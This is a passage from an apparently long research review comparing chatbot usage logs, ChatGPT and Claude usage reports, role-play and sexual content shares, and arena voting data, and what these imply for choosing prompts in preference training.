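All four figures are correct, but coding can appear to dominate this log or barely matter, depending on the unit chosen. The choice of unit also matters in real logs, because message lengths vary widely. The average user message in WildChat has 296 tokens, but the standard deviation is 1,609, so a few very long messages account for much of the text.

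Preference training relies on comparisons between responses. If a developer compares responses only to the opening message of each conversation, the reward model's training data reflects the conversation share, 10% in this example. If the developer compares responses at every turn, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, the data reflects the turn share, 31%. SFT usually averages over response tokens, which gives long answers extra weight. Two developers could start from the same log and train on very different prompt mixes without noticing.

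Classifiers cause a second problem, especially for rare categories. Suppose that 4% of messages concern code, and that a classifier recognizes 90% of those but also mislabels 3% of everything else as code. It will report

$$0.04 \times 0.90 + 0.96 \times 0.03 \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5%. A classifier that looks excellent on paper has inflated the share by more than half. Differences of a few points between studies with different classifiers may therefore mean nothing.

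Restricting a sample to English also changes its topics. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data from India, 88.6% of conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of those in which they expressed feelings or reflected on their lives. An English-only sample would therefore underrepresent these personal conversations. The pattern was similar in Nigeria and Pakistan, and in Brazil with Portuguese in place of English.

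Within a single topic, language use usually differed little between the two kinds of conversation (by a median of 0.8 points), so an English filter mostly removes topics that people prefer to discuss in another language. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a human reviewer found that only 35% of the conversations the classifier had labeled as expressive were expressive.

Large chat logs also contain duplicates. Two of the 20 clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain many near-identical messages built from one template, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that someone submitted them with a script. If scripts wrote 10% of the messages, none of them about code, and a third of the rest concerned code, code would make up 30% of the log instead of 33%. In WildChat, just 211 users submitted one jailbreak prompt 3,903 times.

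Zheng and colleagues left the duplicates in so the log would reflect real traffic. That is reasonable for a record of what a website received, but in training, a thousand copies of one person's template count as much as a thousand different requests.

### How the logs compare with ChatGPT

The companies that run chatbots can count, or at least sample from, all the messages their users send. In the OpenAI study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used models to classify about 1.1 million messages that people sent from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation 3%, and data analysis 0.4%.

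The team drew one message from each sampled conversation, so a debugging session with 40 messages seems to count no more than a single question. The 4.2% may therefore be closer to a share of conversations than a share of messages. If programmers have longer conversations than other people, the true share of messages would be higher.

The sample also leaves out business accounts, users under 18, deleted conversations, and anyone who asked OpenAI not to train on their messages. The last exclusion makes the sample more relevant here, because OpenAI's prompt pools shouldn't contain those messages either.

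Chatterji and colleagues group ChatGPT messages about programming, calculation and data analysis as "Technical Help", and this group's share of all messages fell from 12% in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. They suggest that programmers were moving to code editors and coding agents, which the study doesn't cover. But the total number of messages grew from 451 million a day to 2.6 billion over roughly the same year, so the number of technical messages more than doubled, from about 54 million a day to about 130 million.

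Because of this decline, whether WildChat is unusually technical depends on the date of the comparison. Its coding and mathematics categories add up to 12.8%. In July 2024, two months after Zhao and colleagues stopped collecting, Technical Help made up 12% of ChatGPT messages. The categories don't match exactly and WildChat's figures cover only English, but on this rough comparison, WildChat was about as technical as ChatGPT at the time. A year later it was more than twice as technical as ChatGPT, which shows that a fixed pool of prompts can become skewed as users' needs change.

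WildChat differs more from ChatGPT on writing, which makes up 61.9% of WildChat's opening messages. On ChatGPT, the share was 36% in July 2024 and 24% a year later. Some of the gap may come from how the categories split creative requests, since OpenAI counts brainstorming as "Practical Guidance". Still, a developer concerned about WildChat's skew relative to ChatGPT should probably worry more about stories than about code.

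Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers against human judgments of WildChat conversations. They also classified 100,000 WildChat messages and published the labels, so other researchers can make a like-for-like comparison of the log with the service.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends these statistics to September 2026. In the first release, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month, which is enough to estimate worldwide shares precisely. But the data exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that they probably understate technical use. Coding's share on ChatGPT is thus low partly because programmers can use Codex instead.

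The newer data also include a kind of request that the 2023 logs can't contain, because LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are text only. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages now involve making, analyzing or finding images and other media, and that the share is above 10% in Brazil and Colombia. For a model that handles images, reweighting the old prompts can't make up for this missing coverage.

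### Conversations that users donated or shared

Outside researchers can also ask users for their conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their entire ChatGPT histories, and received 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. They sorted the conversations using OpenAI's categories. Technical Help made up 8.5%, close to the 7.6% total for Chatterji and colleagues' three technical categories. India had the highest share of programming, at 7.6%.

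The agreement is encouraging because the two teams sampled so differently. The donated histories also come from ordinary ChatGPT, which avoids the problem of an unusual website. But the participants came from Clickworker, a site that pays for small online tasks, and people who earn money online may well program more than others do. Two thirds of the participants were men, and many were students.

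Fixed categories can also hide differences in what people want. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used an algorithm to group the conversations without preset categories, the largest group in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English (7.2%), while in Brazil it was health and wellness (9.2%). Two services could have identical shares of "Practical Guidance" and still need quite different prompts.

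For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for share links that people had used to make their conversations public. They collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. English accounts for 61.8% and Japanese for 18.0%, with no other language above 3%.

Japanese speakers send far less than 18% of the world's chatbot messages, so the figure probably reflects who posts links and which links the Internet Archive saved. People also choose which chats to share, and they may be more willing to post a clever answer than a question about a rash.

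"Technical Help" averaged 12.4% of requests across the five services in ShareChat and reached 17.0% on Claude, although the Claude figure comes from only 946 conversations. "Seeking Information" made up 63.3% of requests on Perplexity, which is built around web search, and 34.2% on ChatGPT. These differences between products are larger than many of the differences between logs. Yan and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels on 82% of a test set of 100 messages, all in English.

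Their comparison of datasets also lists a newer, larger version of WildChat, with about 3.2 million conversations from 1.8 million users. The average user message has grown from 296 tokens to 1,993, and conversations have become shorter. People seem to be using the site differently, so the task shares that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024 may not describe the current release.

### How the logs compare with Claude

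Computing is far more common on Claude than on ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) attributes 35% of conversations on Claude.ai to tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. That is about eight times ChatGPT's 4.2%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI classifies messages by the kind of help requested, while Anthropic classifies conversations by the occupation that normally does the task.

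Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) later tried another method, using a classifier to label what each conversation produced. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations in the chat and Cowork products (Cowork handles longer office tasks). Yet the same report puts computer and mathematical work at roughly 30% of Claude's usage. The gap may partly reflect the different products each figure covers. But if a programmer asks how a database index works, the task belongs to a computing occupation and the output is an explanation, so the conversation counts as technical when classified by occupation but not by output.

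Coding agents make tasks even harder to count. When someone gives Claude Code a job, the program splits it into many small requests to the model, and Anthropic's classifier labels each one as a separate task. One instruction can therefore count as dozens of coding tasks, while a question about recipes counts once.

Even with these problems, Claude clearly has more technical use than ChatGPT, partly because of who uses it. Anthropic found in 2025 that countries where few people use Claude tend to have a higher share of coding, while countries with heavy use have more varied uses. This fits the idea that programmers adopt a chatbot before other people do. If so, a log from any chatbot's first months would have a higher share of code than later logs.

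As a source of prompts, WildChat has slightly too much code (6.7%) for a service like ChatGPT (4.2%) and too little for one like Claude (at most 35%). With coding as one category and everything else as another, the coverage factor is almost exactly 1 for ChatGPT and at most about 1.5 for Claude, so neither mismatch is serious by that measure. But this calculation treats all coding prompts as alike. Pasting a short function into a free chatbot in 2023 is a very different request from handing an agent a whole codebase in 2026, and WildChat may contain few prompts that prepare a model for the agent's task.

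The table below lists the main figures. The coding column mixes narrow measures (programming) with broad ones (technical help, computing occupations), so only rows with the same measure and unit are comparable.

| Pool or service | Period | English | Coding or technical share | Unit of the coding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Apr–Aug 2023 | 78.0% of turns | Probably the largest theme, exact share unclear | Mid-length English messages |
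| WildChat, 2024 release | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | 52.9% of turns | 6.7% coding | Opening messages in English |
| ShareGPT | By 2023 | 92.4% of turns | Not reported | – |
| OpenAssistant | By 2023 | 56.0% of turns | Not reported | – |
| ShareChat | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | 61.8% of conversations | 12.4% technical help | User messages |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | May 2024–Jun 2025 | Main language of under half of users (June 2026) | 4.2% programming | Messages, one per conversation |
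| ChatGPT, donated histories from four countries | Dec 2022–Feb 2026 | Varies by country | 8.5% technical help | Conversations |
| Claude.ai | Early 2026 | Not reported | 35% computing and mathematical tasks | Conversations |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | Not reported | About 17% code and technical output | Conversations |

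## How much of the logs is role-play and sex, and what does tuning on them do?

The measured share of role-play ranges from 0.4% of messages on ChatGPT to about half of the text that open models process on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat fall in between, and both contain far more sexual text than collections that volunteers wrote. Different counting methods account for part of the range, and anonymity and a few very heavy users probably account for much of the rest.

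Researchers have tuned small models on both logs, but they tested general quality, not whether the models tended to bring up sex. The closest thing to evidence on that comes from AI Dungeon, a text game whose developer found unsafe material in its own tuning data.

### Sexual content in the two logs

Zheng and colleagues ran every message in LMSYS-Chat-1M through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags text as sexual, violent, hateful and so on. They counted a conversation as unsafe if the classifier flagged any message in it, from the user or the model. By that measure, 54,427 of the million conversations (5.4%) were unsafe, and 33,968 (3.4%) were sexual. The true figures are probably higher, because the team found many harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

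The sexual conversations were spread unevenly across models. Vicuna-33B handled about 3% of all conversations but at least 18% of the sexual ones. It wrote sexual text in about 20% of its conversations, compared with 2% for Vicuna-13B, the site's default. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they left duplicates in these counts, so a few persistent users might be responsible. A developer who kept only Vicuna-33B's conversations would get a much more sexual set of prompts than the full dataset.

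Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers, OpenAI's and an open one called Detoxify, on individual messages in WildChat. OpenAI's flagged 6.05% of user messages and Detoxify flagged 8.12%. Only 3.73% were flagged by both, and 10.46% by at least one. When the team read messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so 10.46% is probably the better estimate.

Most of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were sexual, but the paper gives two different figures for how many. In the main text, 88.51% of flagged user messages were sexual, which works out to 5.4% of all user messages. The appendix puts the sexual share at 5.93% of all user messages, which would be nearly every flagged message. Detoxify's figure is 4.81%. The paper doesn't reconcile these numbers, but all three are roughly one message in twenty.

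Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's classifier on other collections:

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00% |
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who posted their chats | 0.16% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (sample of 1,000) | Visitors to a free site | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free site | 6.05% |

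ShareGPT and WildChat both consist of conversations with OpenAI's models, but the classifier marked 0.08% of ShareGPT as sexual and 5.93% of WildChat, a share about 70 times as large. People chose which chats to post on ShareGPT and presumably left out the sexual ones. WildChat's users agreed to publication beforehand, so it includes conversations that few people would have chosen to share.

### A few users wrote most of the fiction

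Moderation flags can't measure role-play, because most role-play is harmless. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) instead used a language model to find fiction in WildChat's 573,453 English conversations, defining it broadly to include stories, scripts, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. The model read the first three exchanges of each conversation and labeled 34% of conversations as fiction and 10% as sexually explicit. About nine in ten of the explicit conversations were also fiction.

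The researchers checked the model's labels against their own reading of 300 conversations. The model was nearly always right about fiction, but it missed 31% of the explicit conversations, and 16% of the conversations it labeled explicit were not. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the explicit share to about 12%, but the correction is rough because the sample contains only a few dozen explicit conversations.

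In WildChat, 2% of the users who asked for fiction had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 users asked for fiction, after merging IP addresses that seemed to belong to the same person. The 2% would then be roughly 200 people, with an average of nearly 800 conversations each. Together they account for more than a quarter of WildChat's English conversations.

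Some users asked for the same story for months. One user submitted more than 30 versions of a plot in which a news editor travels back in time to stop her parents' forced marriage. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction dropped from 34% to 7.1%.

Two Washington Post reporters used a count between these two. According to beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, they looked at the first prompt each user submitted each day, which limits the influence of heavy users without removing them. The programmer Simon Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that in a random sample of 458 prompts, 21% were creative writing and role-play and 7% were coding. VICE reports another 2024 figure from the same analysis, 7% for attempts to get sexual content. With a sample that small, chance alone could move the 21% by about four points.

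Researchers have therefore published four very different figures for the same log:

| What they counted | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opening messages of English conversations | Assisting or creative writing | 61.9% |
| All English conversations | Fiction, including role-play | 34% |
| First prompt per user per day | Creative writing and role-play | 21% |
| One conversation per user | Fiction, including role-play | 7.1% |

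The top figure is high partly because "assisting" can include ordinary help with an email. The other three figures use similar definitions and fall as the count gives less weight to heavy users.

A developer who trains on WildChat as published gets the 34% share of fiction. The InstructGPT project capped each person at about 200 prompts. If a developer applied the same cap to each person's WildChat conversations, and only the 200 or so heaviest fiction users hit it, fiction would drop to about 17% of the English conversations. The cap would also remove many near-copies of the same request, which add little variety to a training set.

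### Why ChatGPT and OpenRouter look so different

Chatterji and colleagues classify 0.4% of ChatGPT messages as "Games and Role Play". They count requests to write fiction under "Writing", so this figure isn't comparable with any of the WildChat figures above. They have no category for sexual content. Gupta and colleagues criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for publishing usage reports that don't mention sexual content, and suspect that the companies count it under broader categories.

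The true share may be higher than 0.4%, because the ChatGPT sample leaves out deleted conversations and users who were banned, were logged out, or had opted out of training. People who use a chatbot for sexual role-play have obvious reasons to delete the conversation or opt out.

But there are also good reasons to expect more sexual content in WildChat. Zhao and colleagues point out that an anonymous site may attract people who want to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts. People had also shared links to the chatbot on Reddit forums, so members of those forums may be overrepresented. Gupta and colleagues add that some users may have been testing the model's limits. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has compared the same chatbot with and without a login.

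The open models on OpenRouter are at the other extreme. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, attributes about 52% of these models' tokens to role-play and 15 to 20% to programming. The researchers had no access to the text, so they relied on an automatic classifier that processed up to the first 1,000 characters of a 0.25% sample of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. They also excluded prompts that fit no category from most analyses, which may have inflated the 52%.

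Most of this role-play isn't labeled as sexual. Across all models on the service, open and closed, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were tagged as role-playing games and 15.4% as adult content. If the open models have the same split, about 8% of their tokens are adult content, which isn't far from the explicit share of WildChat. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of tokens and the second is a share of conversations.

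The 52% also covers only open models, which handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Across all models, programming had passed 50% by then. People choose different models for different jobs. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens for Anthropic's Claude, while role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds for DeepSeek. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players prefer open models because these tend to have weaker content filters.

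Counting by token also inflates the share of role-play, because each request to a chat model normally includes the whole conversation so far and the model processes the early messages again at every turn. In an invented role-play with 50 exchanges of 300 tokens each, the first request and reply take 300 tokens, the second 600, and the last 15,000, for a total of 382,500. A single question with its answer takes 300. If 1% of conversations are role-plays like this one and the rest are single questions, role-play accounts for

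- 1% of conversations
- 34% of user messages
- 93% of tokens.

Counting tokens also inflates coding's share, because programming requests on OpenRouter routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to how many separate prompts a developer could collect.

The coverage factor from Tang, Chen and He's bound can show which direction of mismatch matters more. Suppose a reward model learns from prompts that are 0.4% role-play, and 52% of the prompts the chat model's users send are role-play. (This treats OpenRouter's token share as a share of prompts.) The factor is about 8. If the two percentages are swapped, it is only about 1.4. By this measure, too little role-play in the pool is a bigger problem for a storytelling app than too much is for an ordinary assistant. But the factor measures only the mismatch in prompts, so it doesn't capture the risk that a model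 learns a habit from role-play and applies it where nobody wants it.

### What tuning on the logs did

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on WildChat conversations and called the result WildLlama. They used the same code and settings as for Vicuna, a chatbot trained on ShareGPT. They tested WildLlama on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of ten.

| Model | MT-Bench score |
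|---|---|
| Vicuna | 6.13 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 6.26 |
| WildLlama | 6.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 |

WildLlama did well at role-play and coding but less well at extraction (pulling specified facts out of a text). In direct comparisons, it beat Vicuna 31% of the time, tied 49% and lost 20%. It did worse against Llama-2 Chat, which was trained with RLHF as well as imitation.

The role-play result is what you'd expect from a log full of fiction. The coding result is more surprising, because coding made up only 6.7% of WildChat's opening messages in English. The number of examples may matter more than their share, since even a small part of a very large log contains plenty of code. MT-Bench also has only ten questions per category, so a few lucky answers could make a model look strong in one.

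WildLlama differed from other models in more than its prompts. It learned to imitate ChatGPT's responses, so any strength at role-play may come from ChatGPT's own skill at it. Vicuna is the most useful comparison because its training data also came from ChatGPT, but the two collections differ in size and in which versions of ChatGPT wrote the answers. WildChat's responses are also longer on average (441 tokens against 348), which may have raised WildLlama's scores from the judge.

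The date of the responses could matter even more for sexual content. WildLlama's training data ended on July 16, 2023. In April and May, the classifiers flagged ChatGPT's replies more often than users' messages. The rate for replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models on June 27. About four fifths of WildLlama's collection period came before the update, when ChatGPT was more likely to write what people asked for. The same prompts a few months later would have produced more refusals, and a model trained on those responses would have learned to refuse more. MT-Bench doesn't measure this, so we don't know how WildLlama behaves when someone asks for erotica, or whether it brings up sex unasked.

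Zheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with LMSYS-Chat-1M. They trained one copy of Llama-2 7B on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 user-upvoted conversations with open models. The first scored 6.03 on MT-Bench and the second 5.86. Vicuna scored 6.17 after training on more than ten times as much text as either.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the prompts in their log are about as good as ShareGPT's, and that the open models' answers limited the second model's performance. Both conclusions are reasonable, although the two training sets differed in prompts as well as answers. An overall score also can't show whether either model improved at role-play.

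These models all learned by imitation. No experiment trained a reward model on prompts from the logs, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about preference prompt pools.

### AI Dungeon

In AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The startup Latitude launched the game in December 2019 with an earlier OpenAI model. Some players soon complained that the game brought up sex unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that one of Latitude's founders acknowledged the problem within days of the launch. That is too soon for Latitude to have retrained the model on its new players' stories, so the behavior must have come from somewhere else.

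In July 2020 Latitude switched to a version of GPT-3 called Dragon. In AI Dungeon's announcement of the model, the company wrote that it had fine-tuned Dragon on data from the game, run A/B tests and gathered feedback. The excerpted list doesn't show whether or how that feedback was used in training, so Dragon isn't a clear case of a model learning from votes.

By 2021, a large share of players' stories were sexual. One player used a security flaw to download adventures from four days in April, analyzed 188,000 of them, and found words suggesting sexually explicit content in 31%, according to Wired. An outside researcher quoted by VICE estimated that almost half of the users were involved with "NSFW" (not safe for work) stories. That estimate would include someone with one such story among many, so the share of players who came for sex may be smaller. These adventures date from after Dragon's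 launch, so they don't show what Dragon had trained on.

In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes that community members found unsafe data in its fine-tuning set. Latitude removed the data and trained a new model. It then discovered that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data, and the game kept producing unsafe content. Some players received bans for text the model had written.

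The cleanup was a rough test of how much the tuning data mattered. It didn't solve the problem, which suggests pretraining was at least part of the cause. But Latitude gives no rates from before and after, so the cleanup may still have helped a lot. The company also doesn't say who wrote the unsafe data, so we can't tell whether the model picked up its habits from players.

Latitude's later models rely on text that other models wrote. According to AI Dungeon's guide to its models, Latitude fine-tuned Muse on synthetic data from several models and also used DPO. For Wayfarer 2, Latitude had one model play the narrator and another the player, then trained on the resulting adventures and on role-play transcripts balanced for sentiment, according to *Wayfarer 2 12B*, a page from Featherless, which hosts the model. This approach lets the developer choose how much romance or violence the training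 data contains, regardless of what its players tend to write.

### Replika, Chai and Character.AI

The evidence here on companion apps comes from users, not from training data. *Me and My Bot* (2026) recounts that Replika, which offers a simulated friend or partner, removed erotic role-play and then reversed course after many users experienced the change as a real loss. This shows that some users cared about the feature, but it doesn't show how the model learned it.

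Even in forums devoted to companion apps, people seldom make sex their main subject. *Me and My Bot* puts sexual role-play at under 8% of Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots, while companionship and romance each had about six times as many. Some forums ban explicit posts, and people may prefer to keep such conversations private. Public posts, including conversations shared on ShareGPT, are therefore a poor way to estimate what a companion app's prompt pool would contain.

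Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, studied more than 30,000 conversations that users of Replika, Chai and Character.AI had posted as screenshots. Most of what users wrote was small talk, though some exchanges were violent or sexually explicit. The chatbots closely matched the users' emotions. A model could learn to do this from users' approval, but a base model also tends to continue a conversation in the same tone, and the screenshots don't show which of these caused the matching.

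Character.AI users create characters for others to talk to and write the greetings that start those conversations. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) collected 2.1 million of these greetings. By a conservative estimate, about one in four characters came from an existing fandom, and common themes included arranged marriages and toxic relationships. The greeting is part of the model's prompt, so a chat can turn romantic because of what the character's creator wrote, even if the tuning data contains no role-play.

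Some Character.AI users on Reddit complain that characters push them into sexual scenes, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). Far more complain that the company's restrictions on what its chatbots may write leave too little sex. These restrictions make user reports even harder to interpret, since a filter can hide a tendency the model still has.

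## What do people ask on arenas, and what does training on it do?

People go to an arena to find out which model is better, and their prompts lean toward problem solving, code and creative writing. About a fifth of the prompts are repeats. Tuning a model on arena data makes it much better at arena prompts, but the main experiment changed both the prompts and the responses, so it's unclear how much the prompts contributed.

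### How the votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, began as the part of Zheng and colleagues' website where visitors compare two anonymous models. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, chosen by the site, side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, calling it a tie, or marking both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied a log of about 1.8 million of these votes, which came from roughly 490,000 IP addresses between May 2023 and August 2024.

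The arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. Reward models are trained with the same formula, but the arena gives each model a single score instead of scoring each response to each prompt. A model's rank therefore reflects its average performance on whatever visitors happened to ask.

The mix of prompts can decide which model ranks higher, even when neither model changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a model that beats a rival 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. If 80% of prompts are of the first kind, the model wins 76% of its votes against the rival. If only 20% are, it wins 34%.

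### The person who asks also judges

Arena voters know what they wanted because they wrote the prompt themselves, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what a customer had wanted. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) call it critical that the same person writes the prompt and votes. They collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes in the spring of 2025 from an arena for models that search the web. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

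Some of that disagreement probably comes from careless voting, but some presumably comes from things only the person asking knew, which a reward model trained on outsiders' judgments would miss.

Arena voters may know what they want without being able to tell whether a response provides it. Voters on Search Arena favored responses with more supporting citations, but they favored irrelevant citations almost as much (the coefficients were 0.285 and 0.273). Because the same person writes the prompt and votes on the responses, the voter's interests and tastes also enter the data together, as they did with Anthropic's crowdworkers.

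Developers who reuse arena data often have prompts without the matching votes. A company that serves its own model to the arena sees every prompt the arena sends to that model. The votes come separately, and under the policy that Singh and colleagues describe, a company can request only 20% of the data on its models. A large developer therefore gets mainly prompts from the arena, and somebody else has to judge the responses.

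Large developers get a lot of these prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They think companies probably use this data, but they have no direct evidence. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Voters have also become harder to please. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes on pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty only lowered this to 1.63 points, so the change seems to have come mostly from the voters. But when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start.

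This is fairly good news for preference training, which mostly relies on which response won. It is more of a problem for a developer who uses "both are bad" votes to filter out poor responses, since a response that was acceptable in 2023 might not have been a year later.

### What people ask

Singh and colleagues write that arena users are disproportionately developers, which may lead to too many puzzles, math problems and questions like how many r's are in "strawberry". They cite an analysis of 33,000 arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

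Miroyan and colleagues had a language model describe how prompts on Search Arena differ from those on the ordinary text arena. According to its summary, text arena users focus on problem solving, programming help and creative writing, while Search Arena users look up facts and want help with decisions. Both arenas are on the same website and use the same voting method, so a different tab was enough to change what people asked.

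Even on Search Arena, only 19.3% of prompts were simple factual lookups. These averaged 17 words, while the other prompts averaged 67. About 78% of the conversations had a single turn, so they would contain little data for a reward model to learn what people want later in a conversation.

The text arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens. Programming requests on OpenRouter routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, so an arena pool with this limit contains no prompts of that size, however many coding questions it has.

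Many arena prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that the arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the collection by an average of 20%, with a peak of 26.5% in March. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word. Presumably many people try a favorite test question on each new model. The arena's public datasets are already deduplicated, so a company that collects prompts through its own API gets a more repetitive pool than a researcher who downloads those datasets.

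The share of arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The figures after August 2024 come only from battles that involved Cohere's models, but that shouldn't matter much because visitors don't choose which models they get.

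Search Arena had a similar language mix in the spring of 2025, with 58.3% English, 11.8% Russian and 7.0% Chinese. Like WildChat, an arena pool from 2025 has about the right amount of English for a service like ChatGPT but probably the wrong mix of other languages. The mix changes so quickly that arena data from 2023 and 2025 are quite different.

### Voters want different things on different prompts

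The first section's formatting example assumed that people's preferences depend on what they're asking. Search Arena provides evidence of this for length. Miroyan and colleagues estimated that the coefficient on response length was 0.334 across all prompts but 0.156 for factual lookups. Between otherwise equal models, the same standardized gap in length would lead the longer response to win about 58% of the time overall and 54% on factual lookups. A reward model with a single weight for length would therefore reward length too much on factual lookups, and a model trained on its scores would learn to pad those answers.

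The same team also tested a model without web search on Search Arena, where it did worse than the search models (p = 0.009), and a model with search on the text arena, where it did about as well overall as models without search. The search model did better on factual lookups (p = 0.012) and may have done slightly worse when people gave it text to process (p = 0.077). So whether search improves a model's rank depends partly on how many visitors ask for facts.

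### What arena votes reward

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured which traits correlate with a response winning. They took 10,000 English arena conversations from the summer of 2024 and had a language model note which response in each pair was longer, more polite, more heavily formatted and so on. They did the same for PRISM, which has about 8,000 conversations centered on controversial and value-laden topics.

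The table shows how often the two responses differed in a trait and, when they did, how often the response with more of it won. (The win rates follow from the agreement scores that Findeis and colleagues report.)

| Trait | Arena: pairs that differ | Arena: win rate | PRISM: pairs that differ | PRISM: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 20% | 73% |
| More bold and italics | 60% | 57% | 2% | 68% |
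| Longer | 96% | 58% | 94% | 64% |
| More polite | 42% | 51% | 58% | 63% |
| More ethical considerations | 19% | 49% | 48% | 64% |
| Less harmful | 6% | 34% | 12% | 69% |

Paired responses differ in formatting far more often in the arena data, probably because people ask for things like code and step-by-step solutions. A comparison can only teach a reward model about formatting if its two responses differ in formatting. If a developer mixed equal numbers of comparisons from the two datasets, about 78% of the comparisons that differ in formatting would come from the arena. A dataset's influence on a habit therefore depends on how often its paired responses differ in that habit, as well as on how many prompts it contributes.

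But PRISM's raters also preferred the more formatted response, and by a larger margin. This counts against the idea that models overuse bullet points because arena-style prompts outnumber those from people who want plain prose. It also suggests that adding value-laden conversations wouldn't make a reward model penalize formatting. However, formatted responses also tend to be longer and more detailed, and raters may have been rewarding that.

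The two groups do disagree about harm. When arena responses differed in how harmful they were, the less harmful one won only about a third of the time, compared with more than two thirds in PRISM. Arena voters also dislike refusals, which may explain part of this difference. Pairs that differ in harm make up only 6% of the arena data, so harm has little effect on the arena's overall ranking. A reward model could still learn from these pairs, and it could learn to prefer the more harmful response from arena votes but the less harmful one from PRISM.

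The difference in prompts could explain this. Someone who asks an arena model for an insulting limerick wants one, while someone discussing abortion with a chatbot may be put off by the same tone. But the prompts may not be the cause. Arena visitors and PRISM's participants are different people, and arena visitors may be more tolerant of rude answers whatever the topic. The two groups also compared responses from different models.

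Findeis and colleagues' results for another dataset, MultiPref, give some idea of how much the choice of rater matters. Two sets of expert annotators, two sets of non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 comparisons. They broadly agreed on which traits they liked, though GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preferences and the experts the weakest. All five preferred longer responses roughly twice as strongly as arena voters did. People judging a stranger's prompt may fall back on length because they don't know what the stranger needed. This is only a guess, because MultiPref's prompts and responses also differ from the arena's.

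The language model's labels are reasonably reliable for style. On a sample of about 100 comparisons, the model agreed with human labels 95% of the time on which response was longer and 89% of the time on which was more structured, but only 64% of the time on factual accuracy.

### Training with 0%, 30% and 70% arena data

Singh and colleagues ran the most direct test of what arena data does to a model. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model with SFT, each for the same number of steps, enough for about 166,000 examples. The share of examples from arena battles was 0% for one copy, 30% for another and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction following, multilingual tasks, math and code.

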